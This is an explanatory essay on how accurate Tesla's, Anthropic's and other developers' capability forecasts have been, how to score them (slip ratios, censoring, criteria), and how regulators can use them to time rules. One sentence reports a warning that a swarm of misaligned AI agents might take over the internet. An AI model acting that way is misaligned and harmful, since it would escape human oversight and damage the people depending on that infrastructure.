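# The accuracy of self-driving and frontier AI developers' forecasts, and their use in timing regulation

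## What developers forecast and why regulators need a date

Companies that build self-driving vehicles or the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier models) regularly make capability forecasts, which are public statements that a system will be able to do a stated thing by a stated or implied date. Legislators and regulators pay attention to these dates because making a rule can take years and they have to decide when to start. They usually get the date from an interested party, meaning a forecaster who gains or loses money, influence or freedom of action depending on what others believe about the date.

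The self-driving forecasters include specialist firms such as Waymo and Aurora and carmakers such as Tesla, Nissan and Toyota. The best-known frontier AI developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Their statements reach customers, investors, potential recruits, the media and legislators at once. Tesla began selling customers an option named "Full Self-Driving" in 2016, when its cars could not drive themselves, so buyers were paying partly for a forecast. According to Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026), OpenAI was preparing a potential $850 billion stock flotation when it said its GPT-6 Astra model had reached human-level general ability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of the people his company hired came because of some responsible practice it was known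 for, and that customers and the media sometimes respond in a similar way. He was writing about safety practices, but forecasts reach the same people.

### Ability, deployment and effect

A date for "driverless taxis" could mean when a car first completes trips with nobody at the wheel (a technical ability), when such cars carry a large share of passengers (deployment at scale), or when road deaths fall or taxi drivers lose their work (an effect on society). These events can be years apart, but some forecasts combine them. Musk's 2019 forecast that a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road by the following year was about both ability and deployment.

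Deployment is hard to predict even for people with no financial stake in it. In IEEE Spectrum in 2020, Margo Anderson described a review of studies of shared self-driving vehicles. One study predicted they would cover 20 percent of all miles driven in 2040, and another predicted 70 percent by 2035. Forecasters who agreed about the technology could still differ this much, because adoption also depends on prices and people's attachment to their own cars.

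General-purpose AI shows the same separation between ability, deployment and effects. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reported that AI agents could by then reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. They also reported that the leading systems had at least 700 million weekly users, and that over half the population used AI in some countries but probably under 10 percent did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Effects were much less clear, since evidence about risks emerges slowly. The employment figures collected in Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) are mixed. A European Central Bank survey found that companies using AI intensively were more likely to add staff, yet employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than expected.

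The date a regulator needs depends on the rule. A safety standard for driverless cars has to be ready when the first car enters traffic, because a single car can kill someone. Support for displaced drivers can wait until the cars are widely deployed.

### What "self-driving" and "AGI" refer to

Even a forecast that is plainly about ability may not specify which ability. The field's engineering standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), advises against the word "self-driving". Some people use it for a vehicle with no driver present, some for a vehicle in which no user is doing the driving, and some for any vehicle whose system does part of the driving. The standard sorts driving features into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5, and forecasts mostly concern levels 2 to 5.

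| Level | What the system does | What the person must do | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and supervise at all times | Limited conditions |
| 3 | Does all the driving | Take over when the system asks | Limited conditions |
| 4 | Does all the driving and brings the vehicle to a safe state if something fails | Nothing; anyone aboard is a passenger | Limited conditions |
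| 5 | The same as Level 4 | Nothing | Wherever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive, within one region of the world |

The "limited conditions" are called the operational design domain, which covers road type, weather, light, speed and geography. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature that works only in freeway traffic jams and one that works only in a particular neighborhood in good weather. A taxi service that runs without drivers in part of one city is therefore Level 4, however well it drives. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is Level 2 because the driver must supervise it.

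A higher level is not always harder to achieve. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades on enclosed tracks, but SAE International points out that a Level 3 car that handles mixed traffic in bad weather is technically much more demanding. A company could keep a promise of "Level 4 by 2028" with a slow shuttle on a fenced campus. The manufacturer also assigns the level, based on the role it designed the system to perform, regardless of how well the system performs it. So a level means little without a stated operational design domain. IEEE Spectrum recalled that Nissan and Toyota had promised self-driving cars for 2020, but listeners could not tell from the phrase "self-driving cars" alone whether to expect cars that could drive on any road or only on a few chosen streets.

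Frontier AI developers have no shared scale equivalent to the SAE levels. Many of their forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system with the breadth of human ability. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Huxiu lists three other approaches alongside this definition: the AI researcher François Chollet looks at how efficiently a system learns, Google DeepMind looks at a profile of cognitive abilities, and Anthropic looks at how far AI speeds up research. A model can meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

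The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 showed the problem with forecasting AGI without defining it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) reports that he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition, test or threshold, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). People argued over whether to call the model AGI, but few disputed that it was very capable. It worked for days on complex tasks and produced proofs that a computer could check.

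Choosing a test would settle only part of that argument. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Huxiu reports that the model could work alone on tasks of about 12 hours if the user accepted success half the time, but only about 70 minutes if the user wanted success 80 percent of the time. A usable forecast therefore has to specify the test, the set-up and the pass mark. OpenAI and Microsoft once had a contract in which reaching AGI triggered certain terms, but they later replaced that clause with a fixed period. They may have had other reasons, but the change suggests that AGI was hard to define even for two companies with a strong incentive to do so.

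### The timing of a rule

A rule also has more than one date. Officials start drafting it, a legislature or agency adopts the text, and its duties become binding on the effective date. After a later review, the duties are kept, changed or dropped. A rule can also take effect in stages. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the report by Bengio and colleagues, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the European Commission's enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act. A rule's lead time is the time from the decision to make it to the day it becomes binding.

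Forecasts matter to regulators because laws take time to make. Suppose a law takes three years to come into force and a developer expects a dangerous ability in two. If the developer is right, a law begun today will come a year late. If the ability takes ten years, the law will bind for seven years before the ability exists, and legislators will have written it without seeing the technology. Some political leaders repeat such forecasts. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in 2025 that she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year.

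The British scholar David Collingridge gave the classic account of this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is still easy to control, people know too little about its harmful social consequences to justify controlling it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (p. 19, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could have foreseen leaded gasoline or urban smog as public problems. Now the problems are obvious, but other technologies and whole ways of living depend on the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, adds that by the time regulators know what to do, groups with an interest in the technology have formed and resist regulation.

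Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI in similar terms. Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Amodei gives an example of the first danger in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious risks but could not tell what form they would take or how to test for them. It feared that a detailed law would impose pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers, so it supported disclosure requirements instead. On the danger of waiting, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes a warning that a sudden leap in capabilities might make mitigation impossible. Demands for more evidence before acting also deserve caution. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that such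 demands served to delay regulation and protect industry in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985.

A forecast can help with this only to the extent that early prediction is possible. Collingridge thought it was hopeless and recommended decisions that are easy to reverse. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, replied that reversibility also costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. He thought most technologies fall between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. For instance, people in 1990 could foresee the consequences of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could foresee those of the car. Croy's argument seems stronger, and it implies that the value of a developer's date depends on how accurate such dates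 have been, which is an empirical question. Even a perfect date would solve only part of Collingridge's problem, because regulators would know when an ability will arrive but not what harm will follow.

### One date, opposite requests

A regulator who accepts a forecast date still has to decide what to do about it. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that "powerful AI", which he likens to a country of geniuses in a datacenter, was likely if existing trends continued for "only a year or two longer". On that basis, he asked for new safeguards for frontier models (mandatory outside testing and government power to block a release) and fewer obstacles for medicines. A drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process, and he expected AI to produce far more candidates than the system could handle, so he asked agencies to set standards now for accepting AI simulations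 in place of some experiments. The two requests are consistent because he thinks the larger danger from AI models is harm and the larger danger in medicine is delay. Someone who judged those dangers differently could accept the same date and ask for the reverse.

That is roughly what happened three months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei worried that a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be capable of taking over the internet within 6 to 12 months, and he called for slower development. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call the same day. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, was among those who replied that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He also suggested that the proposal might be a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules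 that protect the companies asking for them. One can accept Amodei's date and still make the argument about adversaries. If anything, a closer date strengthens it, because losing the lead would matter sooner.

A distant date can be a reason to wait. Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of stronger ones. A company that wants no rule can use the same reasoning. But if a rule has a long lead time, even a distant date can be a reason to start now.

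### Slip and calibration

A forecast's horizon and slip ratio help in judging how much weight its date deserves. Suppose a company, Northway, announces on 1 January 2020 that its vans will deliver parcels in Phoenix with nobody aboard by 1 January 2022. The horizon is the time between the announcement and the promised date, which here is two years. If the vans first do this on 1 January 2026, the forecast has slipped by four years. Its slip ratio is 3, because the work took six years, three times as long as Northway had forecast.

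Slip describes a single forecast, while calibration can only be judged over many forecasts with probabilities attached. Suppose Northway had given the Phoenix date an 80 percent chance, and had done the same for nine other dates. If about eight of the ten events happened on time, Northway is well calibrated, and the late vans are only weak evidence against its forecasting. If only three did, a regulator would be wise to treat Northway's 80 percent forecasts as closer to 30 percent.

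## Turning a public statement into a forecast that can be scored

Northway's Phoenix forecast was easy to score because it named a vehicle, a city and a day. Real statements usually leave some detail unspecified, and the analyst has to decide what they meant. Those decisions can change the score, so the analyst should make them in a fixed order, and make most of them before looking up what happened.

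### From statement to criterion

The analyst first sets a rule for which statements to collect, such as every dated prediction about driverless operation that the company's chief executive made on an earnings call between 2016 and 2024. Collecting only the best-known predictions would skew the sample, since a forecast often becomes well known because it failed. An analyst who already knows the outcomes may unintentionally pick statements that support an existing opinion. The collection also needs a closing date and a list of known gaps. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, dealt with the same selection problem in measurements of AI progress. Costa closed the record on 12 August 2026, explained how 62 AI systems came to be included, noted four that were missing, and called the result an audit sample, not a census.

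For each statement, the analyst records the date, the speaker, the audience and the exact words, taken from a recording or transcript if there is one, because press reports often change the wording. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would soon be writing 90 percent of "the code". Fortune (2025) reported this as 90 percent of "all the code produced". Amodei also said that AI "may" be writing essentially all code within a year, but a photo caption in the same article left out the "may". The analyst records the audience because engineers and diplomats can reasonably interpret the same sentence differently.

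The analyst then has to separate forecasts from goals. A goal is something the speaker is trying to achieve, and missing it is not a forecasting error. Forecasts usually use verbs such as "expect" and "will", while goals use "aim" and "plan". *When AI builds itself*, an essay Anthropic published in June 2026, says the company expected the code written by its AI model Claude to be better than its engineers' code within the year, which is a forecast. It also promises that the company will organize discussions with policymakers in the coming months, which is a plan the company can carry out or drop. Some statements fall in between, such as "our goal is a driverless service by 2027" in a presentation to investors. The analyst can keep these, label them as goals, and report the results with and without them. The label has to be based on the original wording, because a company that misses a forecast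 has a reason to call it a goal afterwards.

A statement that something "may" or "could" happen allows for it not happening, so it is unfair to the speaker to count it as a miss, but counting it as a hit rewards vagueness. The simplest approach is to list such statements separately and leave them out of the hit rate. An analyst who needs to use one can assign it a range of probabilities before checking the outcome, say 20 to 60 percent, and test whether the conclusion holds at both the lowest and highest values. "I think we will" is a weaker hedge. It still implies that the event is more likely than not, so it should be counted with the firm forecasts. A stated probability is better than any of these because it can be graded with a Brier score.

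A condition such as "subject to regulatory approval" limits what the speaker has claimed, so the analyst scores the forecast only if the condition was met and otherwise treats it as void. The analyst should still report how many forecasts were void, because a company whose forecasts are mostly void has given a regulator very little to plan with, even if it has never been wrong.

The next step is to write the resolution criterion, the observable condition that decides whether the forecast came true. It should specify what to count, where, by whose measurement, up to what threshold and by what day, so that a stranger could apply it. For a forecast of "three to six months", the natural deadline is the last day of the range, because the event could still happen in time until then. The analyst writes the criterion using only the statement and its context. If the statement can be read in two ways,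 it is better to write a criterion for each and score both than to pick one.

A chief executive who gives the same date in ten interviews has made one forecast. The analyst keeps the earliest version and lists the others under it, because counting all ten would multiply a single error or success. If the speaker later moves the date back, that is a revision, but the analyst still scores the first date. Otherwise a company could postpone every year and never miss. A statement about a different event is a new forecast, however similar it sounds. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reports that Amodei said in January 2026 that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. That covers far more than writing code, so it does not revise the forecast of March 2025.

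Two people should code the same statements separately and compare their results before discussing them. The percentage of verdicts on which they agree can be misleading when most forecasts fail. Suppose two coders judge 40 forecasts, each calls 32 of them misses, and they agree on 34, or 85 percent. If each had instead called 80 percent of the forecasts misses at random, they would still be expected to agree 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53, which is only moderate on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each coder should also write the resolution criteria independently, because the largest disagreements are likely to be about those criteria.

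### Amodei's 90 percent forecast

On 10 March 2025, Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign-policy institute (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). When the institute's president, Michael Froman, asked about AI's effect on employment, Amodei replied that coding was among the areas where AI was progressing fastest. He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He said that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of the code, though programmers would still have to decide what to build and judge whether a design was secure.

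This passage contains two forecasts and no goals or conditions. The twelve-month forecast is hedged, so it goes on the separate list. The 90 percent forecast is firm, with a deadline of 10 September 2025, but Amodei did not define "the code". Froman had asked about jobs across the economy, which suggests Amodei meant all the code anyone writes. But he introduced the claim with "what we are finding", which could refer to Anthropic's own experience. He also did not say whether a line in a throwaway script counts as much as a line in a finished product.

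If he meant all the code in the world, the forecast was far too high. In September 2025, two reporters at The Information asked Claude to grade it. Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI generated about 40 percent of all code but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of industry surveys is weak evidence, but the other available figures are similar. Nolan cites Microsoft's chief executive, who said in April 2025 that AI wrote about 30 percent of his company's code, and a January 2026 study in *Science*, which found that AI had written about 29 percent of US Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub.

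Nobody seems to have measured when AI's share of the world's new code passed 90 percent, if it has. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), written by someone who had expected the forecast to fail, concluded on 13 March 2026 that AI might well be generating 90 percent or more of the lines written that day, mainly because people were using it to make software that nobody would otherwise have written. If that guess is right, the slip ratio for all generated lines is no more than about 2 (twelve months against the forecast six). The ratio could be much higher for code in production, which was much further behind in 2025.

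*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an October 2025 analysis by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, takes the forecast to be about Anthropic alone, which it calls the charitable reading. It counts code for the sort of work that employees do or might have done, probably as measured by what they commit to the company's shared code repositories. It excludes synthetic data, code that models produce during their own training, and probably scripts that someone runs once and discards. On that basis, Redwood Research estimated the AI-written share at about 50 percent a little over seven months after the forecast, using public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees. The estimate was far enough below 90 percent that a moderate error would not change the verdict.

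Later figures show roughly when Anthropic reached that level. In January 2026 a spokesperson told Nolan that the company-wide share was between 70 and 90 percent, although the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had said "pretty much 100%". According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, followed on 26 October. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports that the filing puts Claude's share of code contributions in September 2026 at more than 90 percent.

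Anthropic therefore seems to have reached the threshold between late May and the end of September 2026, about 15 to 19 months after the forecast. The slip ratio is about 2.5 to 3 against a horizon of six months, or about 3.3 to 4.2 against four and a half months, the middle of Amodei's range. Redwood Research's sceptical estimate of 9 to 15 months was probably a little early too.

The crossing date is still uncertain because the two measurements may not count the same thing. Montoro points out that the prospectus does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a set of changes. If the term includes experimental scripts, the share of merged code could still have been below 90 percent in September. The May figure is probably too low. Anthropic notes that its method misses some of Claude's work, and that the lines not credited to Claude include automatically generated code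 that no person wrote. The same note says that the company's leaders were including scripts and experimental code when they spoke of 90 percent or more. The Decoder's headline about the essay used "over 90" percent, although the measured figure for merged code was over 80. An analyst has to check the outcome against the original source as carefully as the forecast.

Amodei has defended the forecast on a narrower reading. Redwood Research quotes him as saying in September 2025 that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. The next month he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90 percent of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true on many teams, but not uniformly. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the forecast in an early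 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei*, Amodei said, "That happened, at least at some places," and named Anthropic as one.

Redwood Research agrees that AI was writing about 90 percent of merged lines on some teams by October 2025, but says those teams were a minority. If some teams reaching that level is enough, the forecast came true on time or a few weeks late.

| What "the code" means | Evidence | By 10 September 2025 | Slip ratio |
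|---|---|---|---|
| All production code in the world | About 20–25% in September 2025 (The Information) | Miss | Above 1, upper limit unknown |
| Code merged at Anthropic | About 50% in October 2025 (Redwood Research); over 80% in May 2026 (Anthropic); over 90% of "contributions" in September 2026 (Montoro) | Miss | About 2.5 to 3 |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Probably nearer 90% than 50% in October 2025 (Redwood Research); 90% or more by June 2026 (Anthropic) | Unclear | At most about 2.5 |
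| Code merged on some Anthropic teams | About 90% on a minority of teams by October 2025 (Redwood Research) | Hit, or a narrow miss | At most about 1.2 |

The fairest score for the forecast is a miss. An analyst writing criteria in March 2025 could have read the transcript as referring to "all code" or "Anthropic's code", and the forecast failed under both readings unless throwaway scripts count. Nothing in the transcript suggests that Amodei meant only "some teams". He was right about where Anthropic was heading, but the company took about three times as long to get there as he said it would.

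As with Northway's late vans, this one miss is only weak evidence about the forecaster. Redwood Research reasons that "three to six months" implies even odds by about four and a half months, and so perhaps a 65 percent chance by six months. On that reading, Amodei gave about a 35 percent chance of missing the deadline. A sceptic who had put that chance at 70 percent would have given the actual outcome twice the probability, and so deserves some credit, but not much.

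Some critics made the opposite mistake. On the forum GreaterWrong, under the heading *Dario Amodei*, one grader ruled the forecast "False in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines is not a relevant metric. A reader replied that lines are a fairly natural way to measure an amount of code, and that seems right. Amodei complained to Patel that people thought he meant companies would need 90 percent fewer software engineers. The transcript supports him, because in the sentence after the forecast he said what programmers would still do.

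He also called the share of lines "a very weak criterion", and Anthropic's figures support this. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 to 90 percent of that code, the rest came to between 0.8 and 1.6 times the 2024 daily amount, so the amount of code from other sources had fallen by at most a fifth and may have grown. Even if the forecast of "90 percent of the code" had come true on time, a legislator would have been wrong to infer that nine in ten programmers would be out of work.

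### What public ledgers count

Several public ledgers now collect and grade predictions about AI, but their hit rates depend heavily on which forecasts they include.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) listed 11 forecasts as of 4 September 2026. Five were settled, and one of those (20 percent) was a hit, a forecast that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses were Amodei's 90 percent forecast, Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists.

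By its own description, the ledger logs the "loudest" predictions, and a prediction is usually loud because it is surprising. Suppose a developer makes 100 forecasts in a year. Eighty are routine, such as a product launch next quarter, and 90 percent of them come true. Twenty are bold, and 20 percent of them come true. The developer's overall hit rate is 76 percent. A ledger of loud claims would show a rate near 20 percent, while a press office that listed only the routine forecasts could report 90 percent. All three figures would be accurate, but only the 76 percent describes the developer's forecasts as a whole. The figure for bold claims may be the most useful to a regulator deciding how far to trust a bold claim about a new ability, provided that someone collected the claims by a fixed rule.

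The sample is also tiny. Even if the five settled forecasts were a random draw, one hit in five would be compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 72 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). Two of the five did not come from developers. One was Hinton's, and the other was the Olympiad forecast, which came from a bet between the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. None of the three forecasts that developers made was a hit.

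The radiology entry shows how much the criterion can matter. Hinton said that within five years deep learning would do better than radiologists, and that people should stop training them. The ledger records a miss because its criterion is whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and their number in the United States grew by 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023. Hinton's advice about training makes that criterion understandable, but he forecast how well deep learning would perform, and hospitals might keep hiring radiologists even if software read scans better than they did. Two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, check the ledger's verdicts blind, and both agreed with this one. That is close to double coding, but agreement on a verdict does not show that the criterion matches what the forecaster said.

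The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has a larger and more orderly record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the following twelve months, and the next edition grades them. Of 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025, the report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48 percent counting only full hits, or 57 percent with half credit for partial ones. The report gives a reason for every verdict and keeps the original wording, so a reader who disagrees can regrade the list.

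Their hit rate is weak evidence of how well developers forecast. The authors are observers forecasting a whole industry, including company deals, government policy and chip makers' share prices. With half credit counted, the forecasts they made up to 2024 scored 75 percent on industry, 63 percent on research, and 38 percent each on investment and geopolitics, so the total depends on the mix of topics. They also choose predictions they consider unlikely enough to be interesting, so a coin flip is the wrong comparison, as they point out. Every forecast covers about a year, which makes the record a poor guide to a developer's claim about the next five years.

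A yes-or-no verdict at twelve months also hides how late an event was. The State of AI Report 2023 predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. The next year's report graded this a miss, but spending later passed that mark. A slip ratio would distinguish an event that came late from one that never happened.

### Faults to look for in a scored record

Analysts often have to use a record that someone else has scored. The most damaging of the faults that recur in such records is a criterion chosen after the outcome was known. It is usually a qualification that the original statement didn't contain, like "some places" in Amodei's defence. Critics do this too, as the GreaterWrong grader did by rejecting line counts for a forecast about the amount of code. An analyst can correct for this by going back to the first recorded wording and asking whether someone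 who did not know the result could have written that criterion.

Partial credit is harder to judge because some forecasts are half right, and it becomes a problem when the overall success rate depends on it. The State of AI Report graded its ten forecasts from 2025 as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Its success rate is 20 percent if only full hits count, 45 percent with half credit for partial hits, and 70 percent with full credit. Across all 69 forecasts, the same three methods give 48, 57 and 67 percent. A single percentage is not usable without the number of partial hits. The report advises readers to treat its partial verdicts "with appropriate suspicion".

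A company that misses a date may say that its product was ready and blame regulators for the delay. Suppose Northway says this in January 2022, when its vans are still not delivering parcels alone in Phoenix. If its 2020 announcement did not mention approval, the forecast was unconditional and it missed. If the announcement said "subject to regulatory approval", the analyst needs to check whether Northway applied, when, and what the regulator asked for. If Northway never applied, it was not waiting for permission. If the regulator refused because Northway could not show that the vans were safe, the refusal is evidence that they were not ready. The excuse holds only if a complete application was still undecided or a law banned driverless vans however well they drove. In that case the forecast is void, but the analyst can often still score the vans' ability separately, for instance from how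 many times safety drivers had to take over during tests.

A forecast about a benchmark result is harder to score when the benchmark's makers release a new version before the forecast's date. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate. Costa compared the results of seven models on versions 1.0 and 1.1 of this test. On a logarithmic scale the slope was about 1.2, so a doubling on the old version corresponded to growth of about 2.3 times on the new one. Eightfold growth on version 1.0 would be about twelvefold on version 1.1, so a forecast of tenfold growth could fail on the old version and succeed on the new one with the same models. The estimate is rough (the 95 percent interval for the slope runs from 1.02 to 1.39), and Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10 percent difference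 would require about 31 models tested on both versions.

Some successors are different tests. MMLU-Pro, the successor to the knowledge test MMLU, has different questions and answer options and demands more reasoning. For six models with scores on both, Costa found that the slope relating the two scores ranged from about 1 to about 2 depending on the mathematical scale, so there is no single way to convert one score into the other. If a forecast names only "MMLU", the analyst should score it on the version in use on the day of the forecast. If nobody runs that version any more, the analyst should mark the forecast as impossible to resolve and leave it out of the hit rate.

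## Measuring accuracy, worked on Tesla's self-driving forecasts

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has made public forecasts about self-driving cars since 2013. At least 33 of them had reached their deadlines by early December 2026, enough to test the common measures of accuracy and show where each one misleads. Like most public lists of forecasts, this set probably overrepresents bold claims.

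### Hit rate

The simplest measure is the share of settled forecasts that came true on time:

hit rate = hits ÷ settled forecasts

Twenty-eight of the 33 forecasts plainly failed, including those of a car that could drive itself for 90 percent of miles by 2016 and a million robotaxis in 2020. It is less clear whether the other five failed.

| Forecast | What happened | Strict verdict |
|---|---|---|
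| October 2014: 90 percent of miles on autopilot in 2015, highways "for sure" | Tesla released Autopilot for highways in October 2015, with the driver supervising | Partly true |
| August 2022: self-driving "in wide release" in the US by the end of the year | In November Tesla opened its beta software to all North American buyers of the package, but drivers still had to supervise it | Doubtful |
| January 2025: an unsupervised paid taxi service in Austin in June | The service began on 22 June with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat | Right date, but not unsupervised |
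| June 2025: a car drives itself from the factory to a customer on 28 June | A car did so on 27 June | Hit |
| January 2026: production of the Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, starts in April | Production started, very slowly | Hit |

If all five count as hits, the hit rate is 5/33, or 15 percent. If only the last two do, it is 6 percent.

Other collections give similar figures. Greenberg and M., in *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, found 43 dated forecasts by Musk on all subjects, of which seven (16 percent) came true on time. Two of the 17 about Tesla and cars did. They left out anything Musk could easily make happen himself, which removed some easy hits. The satirical website MuskOmeter, in *Tracking Elon Musk Predictions*, gives him 24 percent, but it awards half credit for events that came late. Only eight of its 73 settled forecasts (11 percent)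 came true on time. Half credit is a poor rule because a forecaster's score then rises as the years pass, even if the forecasts were no better. These collections also overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

A hit rate counts a near miss the same as a complete failure. The investment-research firm Hudson Labs (2026) has graded 151 predictions that Musk made about Tesla between February 2019 and May 2026. In January 2020 he said Tesla should comfortably exceed 500,000 deliveries that year. It delivered 499,550, so the forecast counts as a miss, as does the forecast of a million robotaxis that year, when Tesla had none.

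### Delay and slip ratio

Mean delay shows how late events were:

mean delay = sum of (actual date − forecast date) ÷ number of events that happened

It takes no account of how far ahead the forecaster was looking. In April 2019 Musk hoped to launch Tesla's insurance product in about a month, and it arrived 96 days late. In July 2019 he said Tesla's European factory would probably be operating in 2021, and it opened 81 days late. The delays are similar, but the insurance forecast was much worse. The slip ratio brings this out:

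slip ratio = (actual date − day of forecast) ÷ (forecast date − day of forecast)

For the insurance it is 126 days over 30, or 4.2. For the factory it is 972 days over 891, or about 1.1.

A slip ratio can mislead when the horizon is very short. In July 2020 Musk said that Tesla would complete the basic functionality for Level 5 within the year. The horizon was under six months, so by December 2026 the slip ratio was already above 13. In October 2014 he had said that people would be able to sleep in a self-driving car by 2023. Owners still could not do this in 2026, but the ratio for that forecast had only passed 1.3. The difference comes mostly from the horizons, so an analyst should print the horizon beside every ratio.

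The ordinary mean of the ratios of actual to forecast time overstates delay. If one milestone takes twice as long as forecast and another takes half as long, their ratios are 2 and 0.5 and the mean is 1.25, although the two errors are equal and opposite. The geometric mean avoids this, and the median largely does when there are many forecasts.

### Events that have not happened yet

Neither measure can score a forecast of an event that has not happened. Leaving out such forecasts makes a forecaster look more accurate, because they are often the worst ones. For example, MuskOmeter's average lateness multiplier of "2x" for Musk covers only forecasts that eventually came true, and leaves out the 46 that the site lists as failed.

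These are censored forecasts. If an event has not happened by the time four horizons have passed, its slip ratio is unknown but must be above 4, and that is useful information. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Their usual solution is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which can be applied to slip ratios. At each ratio r where an event happened, the analyst multiplies the share still outstanding by

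1 − (events that happened at r ÷ forecasts still being followed just before r)

Six forecasts connected with Tesla's self-driving plans show how this works. The ratios run to 5 December 2026.

| Forecast | Slip ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020: limited release of the Full Self-Driving (FSD) beta in eight days | 1.0 | Happened on the day |
| April 2020: FSD by subscription by the end of 2020 | 1.8 | July 2021 |
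| September 2020: a fully autonomous $25,000 car in about three years | Above 2.1 | Not yet |
| April 2019: autonomous robotaxis in 2020 | 4.0 | First rides with no Tesla employee aboard in January 2026 |
| February 2019: owners can sleep while the car drives by the end of 2020 | Above 4.2 | Not yet |
| April 2019: a million robotaxis in 2020 | Above 4.5 | Not yet |

At a ratio of 1.0, one of the six events happened, so the share still outstanding was 5/6, or 83 percent. At 1.8, one of the remaining five happened, and the share fell to 5/6 × 4/5, or 67 percent. At 2.1, the analyst stops following the $25,000 car, which leaves the share unchanged but reduces the number of events being followed to three. At 4.0, one of those three happened, and the share fell to 67 percent × 2/3, or 44 percent.

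The median slip ratio is 4.0, the point where the share of events still outstanding first reaches half or less. For the three events that happened, the median is 1.8. Beyond 4.0, the data can't be used to estimate when the remaining events will happen, or whether they will.

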